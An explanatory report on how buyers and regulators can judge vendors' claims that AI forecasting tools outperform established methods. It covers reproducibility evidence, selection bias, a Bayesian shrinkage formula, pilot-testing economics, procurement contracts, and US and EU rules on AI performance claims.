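Gundersen and colleagues chose 30 AI papers that included experiments, the ten most cited from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They left out eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't realistically obtain, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22. They fully reproduced six papers, partly reproduced five and failed to reproduce six. The other five attempts gave no result. The paper that introduced the boosting method XGBoost was among the six they fully reproduced.

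Having the original code made a large difference. Six of the seven papers that shared code and data could be at least partly reproduced, compared with five of the 15 that shared only data. Many of the failures may therefore be due to missing details rather than wrong results. Gundersen and colleagues also didn't ask the original researchers for help. An earlier attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers succeeded for 63.5%, and by their account the rate rose to 84% after contact with the original authors.

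These papers mostly introduce methods and are at least ten years old, so they are weak evidence about a company's forecasting product. The social science project is useful because its teams picked claims at random from 54 journals, reviewed each replication plan in advance and used samples that were nearly always large enough to detect an effect of the original size. They found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original for 151 of 274 claims (55%), or 49% when each paper counts equally.

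The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10 in the replications. If a hiring score's correlation with job performance fell that much, the score would account for about 1% of the variation in performance instead of 6%. Some of this drop was bound to happen, because the teams replicated only positive findings, which luck tends to exaggerate. Claims in press releases about AI are also selected for being positive, so luck tends to exaggerate them too.

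The rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. Under the 13 definitions the project tried, it ranged from 29% to 75%. The strictest definition requires the new study's range of plausible values to include the original effect. The most generous pools old and new evidence, so the original result is counted as evidence for itself.

Rerunning the original analysis was a much easier test. The New York Times (2026) reported that when the project's researchers ran the original code on the original data for 143 papers, about 9% of the results were completely different and another 14% were only roughly the same. A company that says an outside firm "reproduced" its results may have passed only this kind of check, which doesn't test whether the AI still predicts better than the established method on new people.

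### Which claims get tested

Critics often check claims that look suspicious, such as the civil-war forecasts, so the failure rates they find are probably higher than they would be in a random sample.

Other kinds of selection make survival look more common than it is. Most developers never test their model on outside data. *Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease* (Xia, Duffner and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of 138 studies had done this, and *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 6 of 23 had. When these two reviews are combined with the kidney-injury review and a lupus review, *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, the share is about 18% of 237 studies.

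The developers in that 18% had access to a second dataset and chose to publish what they found. Developers whose model does badly on a second dataset can retrain it, test it somewhere else or drop the project. Shi and colleagues also left out preprints and studies that only tested an existing model. The latter include most tests by outsiders, who have less reason to hope the model succeeds.

Even independent tests may include mostly the better models. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* started with 144 COVID-19 models and tested four. It dropped 35 for a high risk of bias and 94 because the test data lacked the necessary information. Another 11 couldn't be used to calculate a patient's risk because the papers didn't fully describe the models and the developers didn't supply them when asked. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*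 also excluded some of the worst-rated models before testing the rest.

The *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* review began with 66 models in April 2020 and grew to 606, of which its reviewers judged 7, about 1%, useful. They rated the published evidence against checklists and didn't test the models on new patients. A rejected model might have worked, but nobody could have known that from the paper. Researchers also built these models in a hurry, from early and incomplete data, so 1% is probably much too low for medical AI in general.

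White and colleagues repeated their analysis of published AUCs on papers in *PLOS ONE*, which accepts negative results and doesn't select for novelty, and found the same suspicious excess just above 0.8. Some of the selection that hides failures must therefore happen before a paper reaches an editor, when researchers decide which model to write about.

These counts can't show how far the two biases offset each other. The few small projects that examined code closely mostly covered suspicious models, while the larger reviews of external validation mostly covered models with favourable results. The second bias probably affects the published figure more.

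### A range for survival

Whether a claimed figure holds up depends on how much loss of performance a buyer will accept. With a limit of 0.05, 44 of Yu and colleagues' 86 algorithms pass (51%), and 7 of the 12 kidney-injury studies stay within the limit in every outside group (58%). If researchers had left one failure unpublished for every four tests they published, the first rate would fall to 44 in about 108, or 41%. A range of 40% to 60% covers these estimates. It applies only to models that somebody was willing to test elsewhere, so the rate for all announcements could be lower.

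Estimating how often the ranking survives takes two steps. First, chance accounts for 19% to 38% of leads in image classification, which leaves 62% to 81%. Second, about 55% of papers in the leakage reviews had errors, but it is unknown how often fixing them would erase the lead. It did in all four civil-war papers, but those were unusually bad cases, so a quarter to three quarters is a more cautious guess. On its own, this second step leaves 59% to 86% of leads.

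- Low end: 0.62 × 0.59 = 0.37
- High end: 0.81 × 0.86 = 0.70

So for 35% to 70% of claims that one method beats another, the same method would still come out ahead after checking. The calculation treats chance and leakage as unrelated and mixes evidence from different fields. It also leaves out weak comparators, and accounting for them would lower both ends of the range. The social science rates of 49% and 55% fall inside the range, although that is only a rough check. The fluid-simulation rate of 30%, from comparisons with stronger methods, falls just below it.

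An announcement without a named comparator or a test on outside data probably belongs in the lower half of the range. One backed by a large test against a strong comparator could have a much better than 70% chance of holding up, because the main reasons for failure wouldn't apply.

The full size of a claimed lead holds up least often. In the social science project, 30% of effects were at least as large when tested again, or 20% when each paper counts equally. AI claims may differ, but in the available cases the leads also shrank. This happened to all three fluid-simulation leads that survived and to the lead of Microsoft's AI over doctors.

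These counts can't be used to estimate a range for benefit. To do that, researchers would need to compare decisions made with and without each tool in a representative group of AI tools. The 7 COVID-19 models counted as useful were judged on their potential, and a model could meet that standard without ever changing how a doctor treats a patient.

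## How much to discount an unvetted claim

A hospital can't decide whether to buy a particular tool knowing only that 35% to 70% of rankings survive. It can do better by combining this rough rate with the details of the claim. The inputs in this section are illustrative, so buyers should replace them with their own.

### Whether the claim is true

Suppose 30% of AI tools of a certain kind predict better than the established method, and companies announce a win for 90% of those tools and 40% of the rest. Out of 1,000 tools, companies would announce wins for 270 of the 300 better ones and 280 of the other 700, so 270 of the 550 announcements, or 49%, would be true.

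The announcement raises the chance from 30% to 49% because companies are 2.25 times as likely to announce a true win as a false one. If they announced 90% of each, the chance would stay at 30%. If they announced only 10% of the false ones, perhaps because regulators fined them for it, the chance would rise to 79%. The starting rate matters just as much. With the original announcement rates, the chance would be 20% if one tool in ten were better, and 69% if half were.

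"Better" has to mean better by enough to matter, because nearly every tool is slightly better or worse than its rival. *How large should the next study be?* quotes the statistician John Tukey's remark that any two things differ "in some decimal place".

Independent evidence can move the 49% much further. Colquhoun (2017) calculates in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* that a result of p = 0.05 from a single unbiased experiment favours a real effect by only about 3 to 1, which would raise the chance from 49% to 74%. A result of p = 0.001 from a large enough study favours a real effect by almost 100 to 1, which would raise it to about 99%. A p-value in the company's press release deserves less weight, because the company's test may be biased and the 2.25 already reflects its decision to announce.

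### Why large claims need shrinking

Even a true claim usually overstates the gain. Suppose an AI's true lead in AUC is 0.01, and a company's test has a standard error of 0.02. The company will find a statistically significant difference only about 8% of the time. When it does, the reported difference will average 0.048 in size, nearly five times the true one, and about one in eleven of these differences will favour the wrong method.

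In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommend this kind of calculation for any striking result. One of their examples is a survey in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter first. Earlier research suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from a survey of that size would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

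Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the exaggeration gets worse as a study's power falls. Power is the chance that a study will detect the effect being tested, and it is often low even in randomised trials. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated a median power of 13% across 23,747 such trials. They found that a result that only just reaches significance typically overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7.

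Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, said he wouldn't typically use the exaggeration calculation himself, because he doesn't want to summarise evidence by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, given how firmly Gelman and Carlin's 2014 article recommends the calculation. Shrinkage needs no significance cut-off, so it avoids this problem. It combines the reported gain with what similar tools have usually achieved.

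### The shrinkage formula

A buyer can estimate a tool's true gain from the record of similar tools and from the claim itself. The true gains of similar tools average *m*, with a standard deviation of *τ*. The claimed gain *y* differs from the true gain because of chance, with a standard error of *s*, and bias, such as leakage or a weak comparator. The buyer doesn't know the size or direction of the bias, so the formula treats it as averaging zero with a standard deviation of *b*.

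The claim therefore varies around the true gain with a variance of s² + b². If everything follows a bell curve, the best estimate weights each source by one over its variance:

estimate = [m/τ² + y/(s² + b²)] / [1/τ² + 1/(s² + b²)]

This simplifies to:

estimate = m + w(y − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + s² + b²)

The weight *w* is the share of the gap between the usual gain and the claimed gain that the buyer should believe. With no bias and a usual gain of zero, this is van Zwet and Cator's formula.

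Suppose a company claims an AUC gain of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.02. Similar tools usually gain 0.01, with a spread of 0.03, and the bias has a spread of 0.04.

- w = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0004 + 0.0016) = 0.31
- estimate = 0.01 + 0.31 × 0.07 = 0.032

The buyer should expect a gain of about 0.03, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.08. If independent researchers then run their own test and also find a gain of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.02, the buyer can drop the bias term. This raises the weight to 0.69 and the estimate to 0.058, with a range from about 0.03 to 0.09. If the independent test finds a smaller gain, the buyer should use that figure in the formula instead.

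This fits the first calculation fairly well. If "better" means a gain of at least 0.025, about 31% of similar tools are better, and the claim raises the chance that a tool is better to about 61%. That is higher than the earlier 49%, partly because the formula also uses the size of the claimed gain.

### What the bias allowance does

The bias term limits how much a buyer can learn from a company's own test, however large it is. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (Röver and Friede, 2025) shows that allowing for bias is equivalent to counting only a fraction of a study's data. In the example, that fraction is s² / (s² + b²), or 0.2, so a company test of 1,000 patients counts as much as an unbiased test of 200. Even a company test of a million patients would count no more than an unbiased test of 250.

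Other researchers have applied similar discounts to different types of study. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. Those weights apply to a slightly different part of the calculation, and they are judgements rather than measurements.

Allowing for bias doesn't always shrink an estimate. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) asked assessors to judge the likely biases in eight studies of a treatment for pregnant women. The adjustment made the estimated effect about 10% stronger and almost tripled its variance. Turner and colleagues separate bias caused by a lack of rigour in the study from bias caused by a lack of relevance to the target setting. An independent test at another hospital deals with the first problem but only partly with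 the second, so a buyer whose patients are unusual should still include a small bias term.

### How each input moves the result

| Change to the example | Estimated true gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.032 |
| Claimed gain of 0.16 instead of 0.08 | 0.057 |
| Standard error of 0.01 instead of 0.02 | 0.034 |
| Usual gain of 0.03 instead of 0.01 | 0.046 |
| Spread of true gains of 0.015 instead of 0.03 | 0.017 |
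| Spread of true gains of 0.06 instead of 0.03 | 0.055 |
| Bias spread of 0.02 instead of 0.04 | 0.047 |
| Bias spread of 0.08 instead of 0.04 | 0.018 |
| Bias that averages 0.03 instead of zero | 0.022 |
| No bias term | 0.058 |

Halving the standard error, which takes about four times as many patients, barely changes the estimate, while halving the bias spread raises it by almost half. A company that wants buyers to believe its figure would therefore gain more from letting outsiders run the test than from adding patients to its own.

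The standard error in an announcement may also be too small. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) points out that a conventional validation study treats the model as fixed, although different training data would have produced a different model. This extra uncertainty matters little to a hospital buying one finished model, but more if the company will retrain the model for each customer.

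The usual gain is hard to pin down. For models that use ordinary patient records, 0.01 is slightly generous, since regression did as well as machine learning on average in fair comparisons. For images or text it is probably too low. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* reports average AUCs of 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression in predicting leaks after stomach cancer surgery. That gap of 0.07 is weak evidence of the usual gain, because only two of the studies used machine learning and the two kinds of model were tested on different patients. A buyer who relied on it would believe almost all of the 0.08 claim.

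Gelman and Carlin warn that published effects tend to be too large, so the typical gain reported in the literature may itself need shrinking. A review gives a better estimate if it compares AI with established methods within each study and then excludes studies with a high risk of bias, as *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches* does for blocked heart arteries.

Evidence on bias is also patchy. In a review of stomach cancer models, *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer*, the median drop in AUC between development and validation was 0.029, but individual results ranged from a rise of 0.044 to a fall of 0.290. These are changes in each model's own AUC. The established method may also do worse on the new patients, so the bias in the model's lead over it could be smaller.

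Buyers needn't discount a claim further just because companies announce their most impressive results. *Understanding and adjusting the selection bias from a proof-of-concept study* (2020) explains that the estimate already accounts for this selection if the prior (here, the usual gain and its spread) is appropriate. The prior must therefore describe all tools of that kind, including those with unannounced results. If a company reports only the best of many tests of a single tool, the resulting inflation belongs in the bias term instead.

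The formula works badly for extreme claims. It would turn a claimed gain of 0.30 into an estimate of 0.10, when the most likely explanation is a serious error. One remedy is to let the bias occasionally be very large, so that the calculation attributes more of a claim to bias the further the claim lies from the usual gain. AUCs near 1 also need care, because an AUC cannot exceed 1. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) converts each AUC to ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)) before averaging, and a buyer can do the same before shrinking a claim.

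Anyone can choose the inputs to get the answer they want. The same worry came up when the FDA published draft guidance in January 2026 on using prior information in trials of drugs and biological products. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek suggest stating the prior clearly and showing readers how much it affects the result. A hospital could do both by writing down its inputs before it meets the vendor and attaching a table like the one above to its decision.

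### Adopt, refuse or test

A buyer's decision should also depend on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a hospital expects to use a tool for 24 months before something better replaces it. A good tool would be worth $20,000 a month more than the established method, and a bad one would cost $30,000 a month in missed cases and wasted time. The hospital has to estimate these figures from what staff would do differently, because it can't calculate them from an AUC gain.

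The hospital could refuse the tool or adopt it for the full 24 months. It could also run a six-month silent pilot, in which staff don't see the tool's forecasts. Or it could start using the tool immediately, keep the old method running for comparison, and drop the tool after six months if it fails. Either test costs $40,000 and passes 90% of good tools and 20% of bad ones.

If the tool has a 49% chance of being good, the silent pilot gives the hospital a 0.49 × 0.9 chance of using a good tool for 18 months, which adds $159,000 to the expected gain. There is also a 0.51 × 0.2 chance of using a bad tool for 18 months, which subtracts $55,000. After paying $40,000 for the test, the hospital has an expected gain of about $64,000.

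| Chance that the tool is good | Refuse | Silent pilot | Use while testing | Adopt for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | **$0** | −$18,000 | −$108,000 | −$360,000 |
| 49% | $0 | **$64,000** | $31,000 | −$132,000 |
| 70% | $0 | $154,000 | **$184,000** | $120,000 |
| 90% | $0 | $241,000 | $331,000 | **$360,000** |

With these figures, refusing the tool is best if the chance that it is good is below 34%, and the silent pilot is best from there to 60%. Above 60%, it is better to use the tool while testing it, and above 84% the test costs more than it saves. The 60% threshold comes from comparing the cost of using a bad tool for a month ($30,000) with the cost of going without a good one for a month ($20,000). If a bad tool cost only $5,000 a month, the hospital should start using the tool once the chance passed 20%, provided it could still drop it easily.

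Using a tool while testing it works only if the hospital can return to its old method. A hospital that retires its old checklist or signs a three-year contract has in effect adopted the tool outright. Live tests are also harder to interpret, because staff who act on the forecasts can change the outcomes, as may have happened with the revised Epic sepsis model.

A pilot must include enough people with the outcome to be useful. If both methods have AUCs of around 0.75 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the hospital needs about 200 patients with the outcome to get a standard error of 0.02 for the difference in AUC, or about 4,000 patients in total if 5% have the outcome. If the hospital then accepts any tool with a measured lead of at least 0.015, it will accept about 89% of tools with a true lead of 0.04 and 23% of those with none, close to the rates in the example. A clinic that sees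 500 patients in six months would learn very little by itself and should pool its data with others.

Statisticians call this kind of reasoning value-of-information analysis, and *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies it to testing risk models. If the hospital could learn immediately and for certain whether the tool was good, it would gain $480,000 in 49% of cases and refuse the tool in the rest. The average gain would be about $235,000, so the hospital should not pay more than that for any test.

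### The case against heavy discounting

The strongest objection to discounting unvetted claims is that vetting can take longer than the useful life of the product. Microsoft's diagnostic system took nearly 16 months to go from announcement to journal, and by then the company had replaced the underlying model. Published evidence can lag much further behind. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* reviewed 142 studies, and about half of the 218 model tests in them used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI launched in 2022. A hospital that relies on such studies in late 2026 is mostly reading about a model several generations old.

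In the example, if the hospital waits 16 months for a free study as accurate as its own pilot, the tool has eight months of use left, and the expected gain falls from $64,000 to about $46,000. If the company replaces the tool at 16 months, the gain is zero. If the tool's useful life were only 12 months, the six-month pilot would lose about $5,000, while an equally accurate two-month pilot would gain $18,000. Several hospitals testing together could collect enough patients in two months.

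Fast progress also makes the record of past tools a poor guide to new ones. If recent models are much better than those in the reviews, a usual gain of 0.01 is too low. Van Zwet and colleagues accept that many statisticians would object to treating a new trial as another draw from thousands of old ones, and the objection is stronger for technology that changes every few months. A buyer can allow for this by raising the usual gain or widening the spread. Doubling the spread to 0.06 raises the estimate from 0.032 to 0.055, almost as much as independent validation does. But a newer model can still be tested with leaked data or against a weak comparator, so the bias term should stay.

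Strict standards also reject some things that work. Habibzadeh's *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* (2024) reanalysed 22,500 trials and found that 28.5% were significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but only 14.2% at p < 0.005. The stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more real effects, and it doesn't generally reduce the combined harm from the two errors. A flexible threshold designed to minimise that harm accepted even fewer trials, 9.9%, or about a third of those that had passed at 0.05.

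The established method may not have been properly tested either. Ban, Stevens and Perera (2018), in *Predictors for independent external validation of cardiovascular risk clinical prediction rules*, point out that most rules for predicting heart disease have never been externally validated. A hospital that requires external validation for the AI but not for the checklist it already uses is applying a double standard. If nobody knows how well the checklist works on the hospital's patients, the AI's true lead could be much larger than usual, or negative. A pilot that scores both methods on the same patients would also test the checklist, possibly for the first time.

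A heavily discounted claim can still justify using a tool. In the example, the buyer believes less than half of the claimed gain, but there is still about a 90% chance that the tool is at least somewhat better. If the tool costs little, does no harm when it is wrong and is easy to remove, a gain of 0.03 may be enough reason to start using it.

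## What buyers and regulators can require

A buyer who reduces a claimed gain to allow for exaggeration is still relying on the vendor's figure. Measuring the gain directly is better, and a buyer can do most of that before signing a long contract or acting on any forecast. It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks, so the buyer can reject a weak tool before spending much on it.

### Questions for the vendor

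The CHRO Association, an American group of senior human-resources executives, lists 13 questions for vendors in its guide *How to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Employment Tools from Vendors*. The guide's red flags on validity include testimonials, cherry-picked results and evidence only from other organisations. It also recommends checking that the vendor's development sample resembles the buyer's own applicants, and warns against samples from websites that pay anonymous people to take part in studies.

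None of the 13 questions asks how the tool compares with the interviews or tests the employer already uses. A buyer weighing a claim that AI predicts better should therefore add some:

- Which method did the tool beat, who set that method up, and did it have the same information?
- Which people, places and dates did the test cover, and who chose them?
- How many models and customers did you test, and what were the other results?
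- Is the version you tested the one you are selling?
- When do staff record each piece of information the tool uses?
- Who outside the company has run the tool, and can we speak to them?

Vendors will probably find the request for other results hardest to answer. HireVue's white paper, for example, gives six correlations but not the number of customers it studied.

Two reporting standards provide more detailed questions. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, including items on the source of the data, missing values, sample size and access to the code. REFORMS, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published the same year, has 32 questions for any science that uses machine learning, including a section on leakage. A hospital could ask a vendor to complete TRIPOD+AI, and an employer or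 lender could use REFORMS.

A completed checklist shows what the developers disclosed. A weak study can satisfy every item if the developers describe it honestly, and developers who haven't noticed data leakage will answer the questions about it wrongly. Unanswered items are often more useful, because they show the buyer what to test.

### A test on past cases

The CHRO Association advises buyers to require a validity study in their own organisation. ERE's *What Happens to AI Hiring When the Uniform Guidelines Disappear?* (2026) recommends that employers do so even when the vendor's evidence is strong.

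A hospital or lender can start by testing the tool on its own past cases. It gives the vendor the inputs, withholds the outcomes so that the vendor can't adjust the tool to fit them, and gets back one forecast per case. The cases should date from after the end of the tool's training data and include those with missing information.

The buyer can accidentally introduce leakage here. A patient's file from last year contains everything staff eventually recorded, including billing codes they added after the patient went home. The hospital has to rebuild each record as it stood when the tool would have made its forecast. If the hospital's system doesn't store the time of each entry, the hospital should skip this test and go to the silent run.

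The buyer should run its current method and a simple baseline on the same cases as the AI. For the baseline, a statistician can fit a regression with a few obvious predictors to older cases and not adjust it afterwards. If the AI beats the current method but only matches the regression, the regression is a cheaper way to get the same improvement. Before seeing any results, the buyer should also write down which measure it will use, which cut-off staff would act on and how large a lead would justify the price.

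Employers have a harder time because their past applicants never took the AI assessment. ERE suggests two kinds of study. In a concurrent study, current employees take the assessment and the employer compares their scores with their performance ratings. In a predictive study, the employer scores applicants and later checks how well those it hires perform. The concurrent study is faster, but current employees aren't competing for a job and may not try as hard.

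Many employers are also too small to find out whether an AI tool predicts performance better than a structured interview. Suppose an AI score has a true correlation of 0.24 with performance, as in HireVue's peer-reviewed study. An employer would need about 135 people with both a score and a performance rating to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Showing that a structured interview with a correlation of 0.32 does better would take about 1,100 people who had been through both the AI assessment and the interview, assuming the two scores correlate 0.5. A medium-sized company can therefore check whether the tool predicts performance at all, but it will need other companies' data to compare the tool with an interview.

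### A silent run

In a silent run, the tool makes forecasts about new cases as they arrive, but staff don't see the forecasts. This catches problems that don't show up in past cases, such as a blood test result that usually reaches the system two hours late. It also rules out leakage from the future, because the outcomes haven't happened yet.

The buyer should keep the tool at one version, store every forecast with the time it was made, and log the cases in which the tool produced nothing. The buyer should also score the established method at the same moments. For a warning system, the hospital should count only forecasts made before staff acted, and should count alerts the way nurses would receive them. Both choices lowered the measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis models.

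During a silent run, staff don't see the tool's alerts, so if the tool is good, it may flag a patient they have missed without their knowing. A hospital can appoint someone outside the ward to watch the results and stop the run early if the tool is clearly finding such patients. If the tool passes, the hospital can switch it on in one ward after another, in random order, and compare wards that have it with wards still waiting. That comparison gives the hospital its first evidence of whether patients do better with the tool.

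For an employer, a silent run lasts until managers can judge the new employees. ERE recommends tracking a tool over years rather than months, because its accuracy may drift as jobs and labour markets change.

### Contracts and who pays

The CHRO Association counts validation among the buyer's costs, along with buying, installing and running the tool. The vendor could pay for validation instead, since it gains most from a good result, but a vendor that runs the test can also influence it. Who controls the test matters more than who pays for it. FICO, for example, paid for a credit-score comparison that anyone can rerun. A reasonable split is for the vendor to pay while the buyer holds the outcome data, picks the analyst and keeps the right to publish.

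The contract can also tie part of the fee to the result. The pilot described earlier passes 89% of tools with a true AUC lead of 0.04 and 23% of tools with none. If $50,000 of a $100,000 fee depends on passing, the vendor of a tool with that lead would lose $5,500 on average, and the vendor of a tool with no lead would lose $38,500. A vendor that knows its tool is weak has a strong reason to refuse these terms. Some good start-ups will refuse too, because they can't wait six months for the money.

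Payment should depend on accuracy in the silent run. Lower mortality or staff turnover matters more to the buyer, but both depend on what staff do and on other things the vendor doesn't control. ERE also recommends writing audit, disclosure and data-access rights into the contract. Buyers should ask for notice of every new version, a repeat of the test when the model changes, and the right to end the contract without penalty if the model fails.

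### What small organisations can do

A small clinic or firm can't detect a small lead over an established method, but it can catch a large failure with a short test. Workado advertised software that it said could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, according to National Law Review. A customer could have checked the claim with 20 texts of known origin. A tool with 98% accuracy would make four or more mistakes in fewer than one in a thousand such tests, while a tool with 53% accuracy would do so in more than 99% of them.

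Small organisations can pool their data through a trade association or a network of clinics, as long as they all run the same version of the AI system and count outcomes the same way. They can also ask a larger organisation nearby for its results, hire an expert for a day to read the vendor's technical report, and sign contracts for only a few months at a time. Waiting is often reasonable too, since another organisation's test may show whether the vendor's claim is true.

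### Rules against false claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, filed a complaint over Workado's accuracy figure in April 2025. The Federal Register notice (2025) describes the claim as false, misleading or unsubstantiated when the company made it. The ban on unsubstantiated claims matters most for unvetted claims, because a company can break it without anyone proving that its product is bad. The company must have the evidence when it makes the claim, but nobody asks to see it unless the agency investigates.

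The FTC's final order bars Workado from advertising accuracy without "competent and reliable evidence". According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the company must also keep that evidence, tell affected customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for four years. The agency alleged that Workado had trained the tool almost exclusively on academic writing, so selling it for other kinds of text resembles selling a hospital model for patients unlike those in its training data. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes the standard of evidence for AI performance as still developing.

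The FTC's case against IntelliVision concerned something closer to a claim of superiority. The company advertised its facial recognition software as having one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. In its December 2024 complaint, the agency cited public tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, in which the company's algorithms did not rank among the top 100. The public ranking made the claim easy to check, but no similar ranking exists for hiring software. The FTC also has little authority over non-profit organisations, so it can do little about a university's press release.

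The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, so it acts on what companies tell them. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had claimed to use clients' data to predict which companies were about to succeed. In June 2024, the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a recruiting start-up that said it used AI to find diverse candidates, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million. The alleged lies concerned Joonko's customers, revenue and number of candidates, so the case shows little about how the SEC would treat an inflated correlation with job performance, although people often cite it as an example of exaggerated AI.

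Texas used its consumer protection law against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. In September 2024, the state's attorney general announced a settlement in which Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. The company agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures or to have an independent auditor check them.

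### Rules that apply before sale

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning it has the same purpose and is about as safe and effective. The maker doesn't have to show that the device beats a doctor or a checklist, so FDA clearance isn't evidence that it does. A 2016 law exempts some software from FDA device regulation if clinicians can review its reasoning.

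The EU's AI Act will apply to more of these forecasting tools. It treats AI used in hiring, university admissions and credit scoring as high-risk, along with much of the AI in medical devices. Providers of such systems will have to test them on data that is representative enough, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. For hiring, admissions and credit, most providers will assess their own compliance. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, a European buyer can put the same requirements into its contract.

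### The Uniform Guidelines in late 2026

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, treat a test or other hiring method as discriminatory if it rejects a much larger share of one race, sex or ethnic group than another, unless the employer has validated it. The employer is responsible for validation even if it bought the tool, and the CHRO Association warns that a vendor's claims alone aren't a sufficient defence.

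The US government is now dismantling the guidelines. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the main federal law against discrimination at work. The opinion treats aptitude tests and similar methods as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, and describes the defence available to employers as "not a high bar". On that reading, an employer would rarely need a validity study.

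Fifteen days after the opinion, the White House office that reviews regulations renewed the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026). In July, the Office of Personnel Management removed the guidelines from the rules for federal hiring but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November, effective January 2027. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that such dates are only estimates, and that rescission by the EEOC wouldn't change how other agencies apply the guidelines.

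By late October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines. They appear to be still in force, since no final rule seems to have followed by early December, but probably not for long. The separate plan to end the record-keeping requirements has to go through public comment first.

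Employers would still be liable after rescission. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't have the force of law. Title VII still requires an employer to show that a method with unequal effects is job-related, and workers and states can still sue. Rescission would remove the agreed way of showing that a method is job-related. SIOP (2025), the psychologists' professional body, strongly opposes rescission and wants a modern replacement if it happens, because otherwise courts and states would each set their own standards. An employer that has kept its validation records would be in the best position under any of those standards.

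Ogletree Deakins reports that a growing number of places require bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits generally compare selection rates or scores between groups, so a tool that scored applicants at random would usually pass. In January 2026, job seekers sued Eightfold AI, arguing that its scores are consumer reports under the law that governs credit files. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could see and dispute their data, but Eightfold still wouldn't have to prove that its scores predict job performance.

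| Rule | What the company or employer must show | When |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Evidence for the claim as worded | It must have the evidence when it makes the claim |
| SEC | That it did not mislead investors | If the SEC investigates |
| Texas settlement (Pieces only) | How it calculates its figures, or an independent audit | When it advertises them |
| FDA 510(k) clearance | Equivalence to a device already on sale | Before sale |
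| EU AI Act | Appropriate accuracy, tested on representative data | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Title VII | That the method is job-related | After a plaintiff shows that it has unequal effects |

None of these rules requires a company to prove that its AI predicts better than the established method unless the company has advertised that it does. The closest they come is the last stage of a Title VII case, when a plaintiff can win by showing that an equally effective method would have had less unequal effects.

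### The argument over proof before sale

A regulator could go further and require evidence that a tool predicts better than established methods before a company sells it. The main objection is cost, which would fall hardest on small companies. If a proper study costs $300,000, a company with 1,000 customers pays $300 per customer, while a start-up with ten pays $30,000. Large companies also find it easier to get data and lawyers. Two objections to heavy discounting, delay and double standards, apply here too.

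The present system also favours large companies. The CHRO Association says that employers without the expertise to vet AI tools tend to trust vendors and copy other employers. Hospitals got Epic's first sepsis model from the company that already supplied their records system, and a start-up with a better model had no accepted way to show that it was better.

Shared tests could remove much of the cost objection. NIST runs the same facial recognition test for any developer that submits an algorithm, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's public loan records let anyone compare credit scores. A hospital network could test sepsis models in a similar way by holding the data itself and running each vendor's model on it. Shared tests of hiring tools would be harder, because employers measure performance in different ways and rarely share the results.

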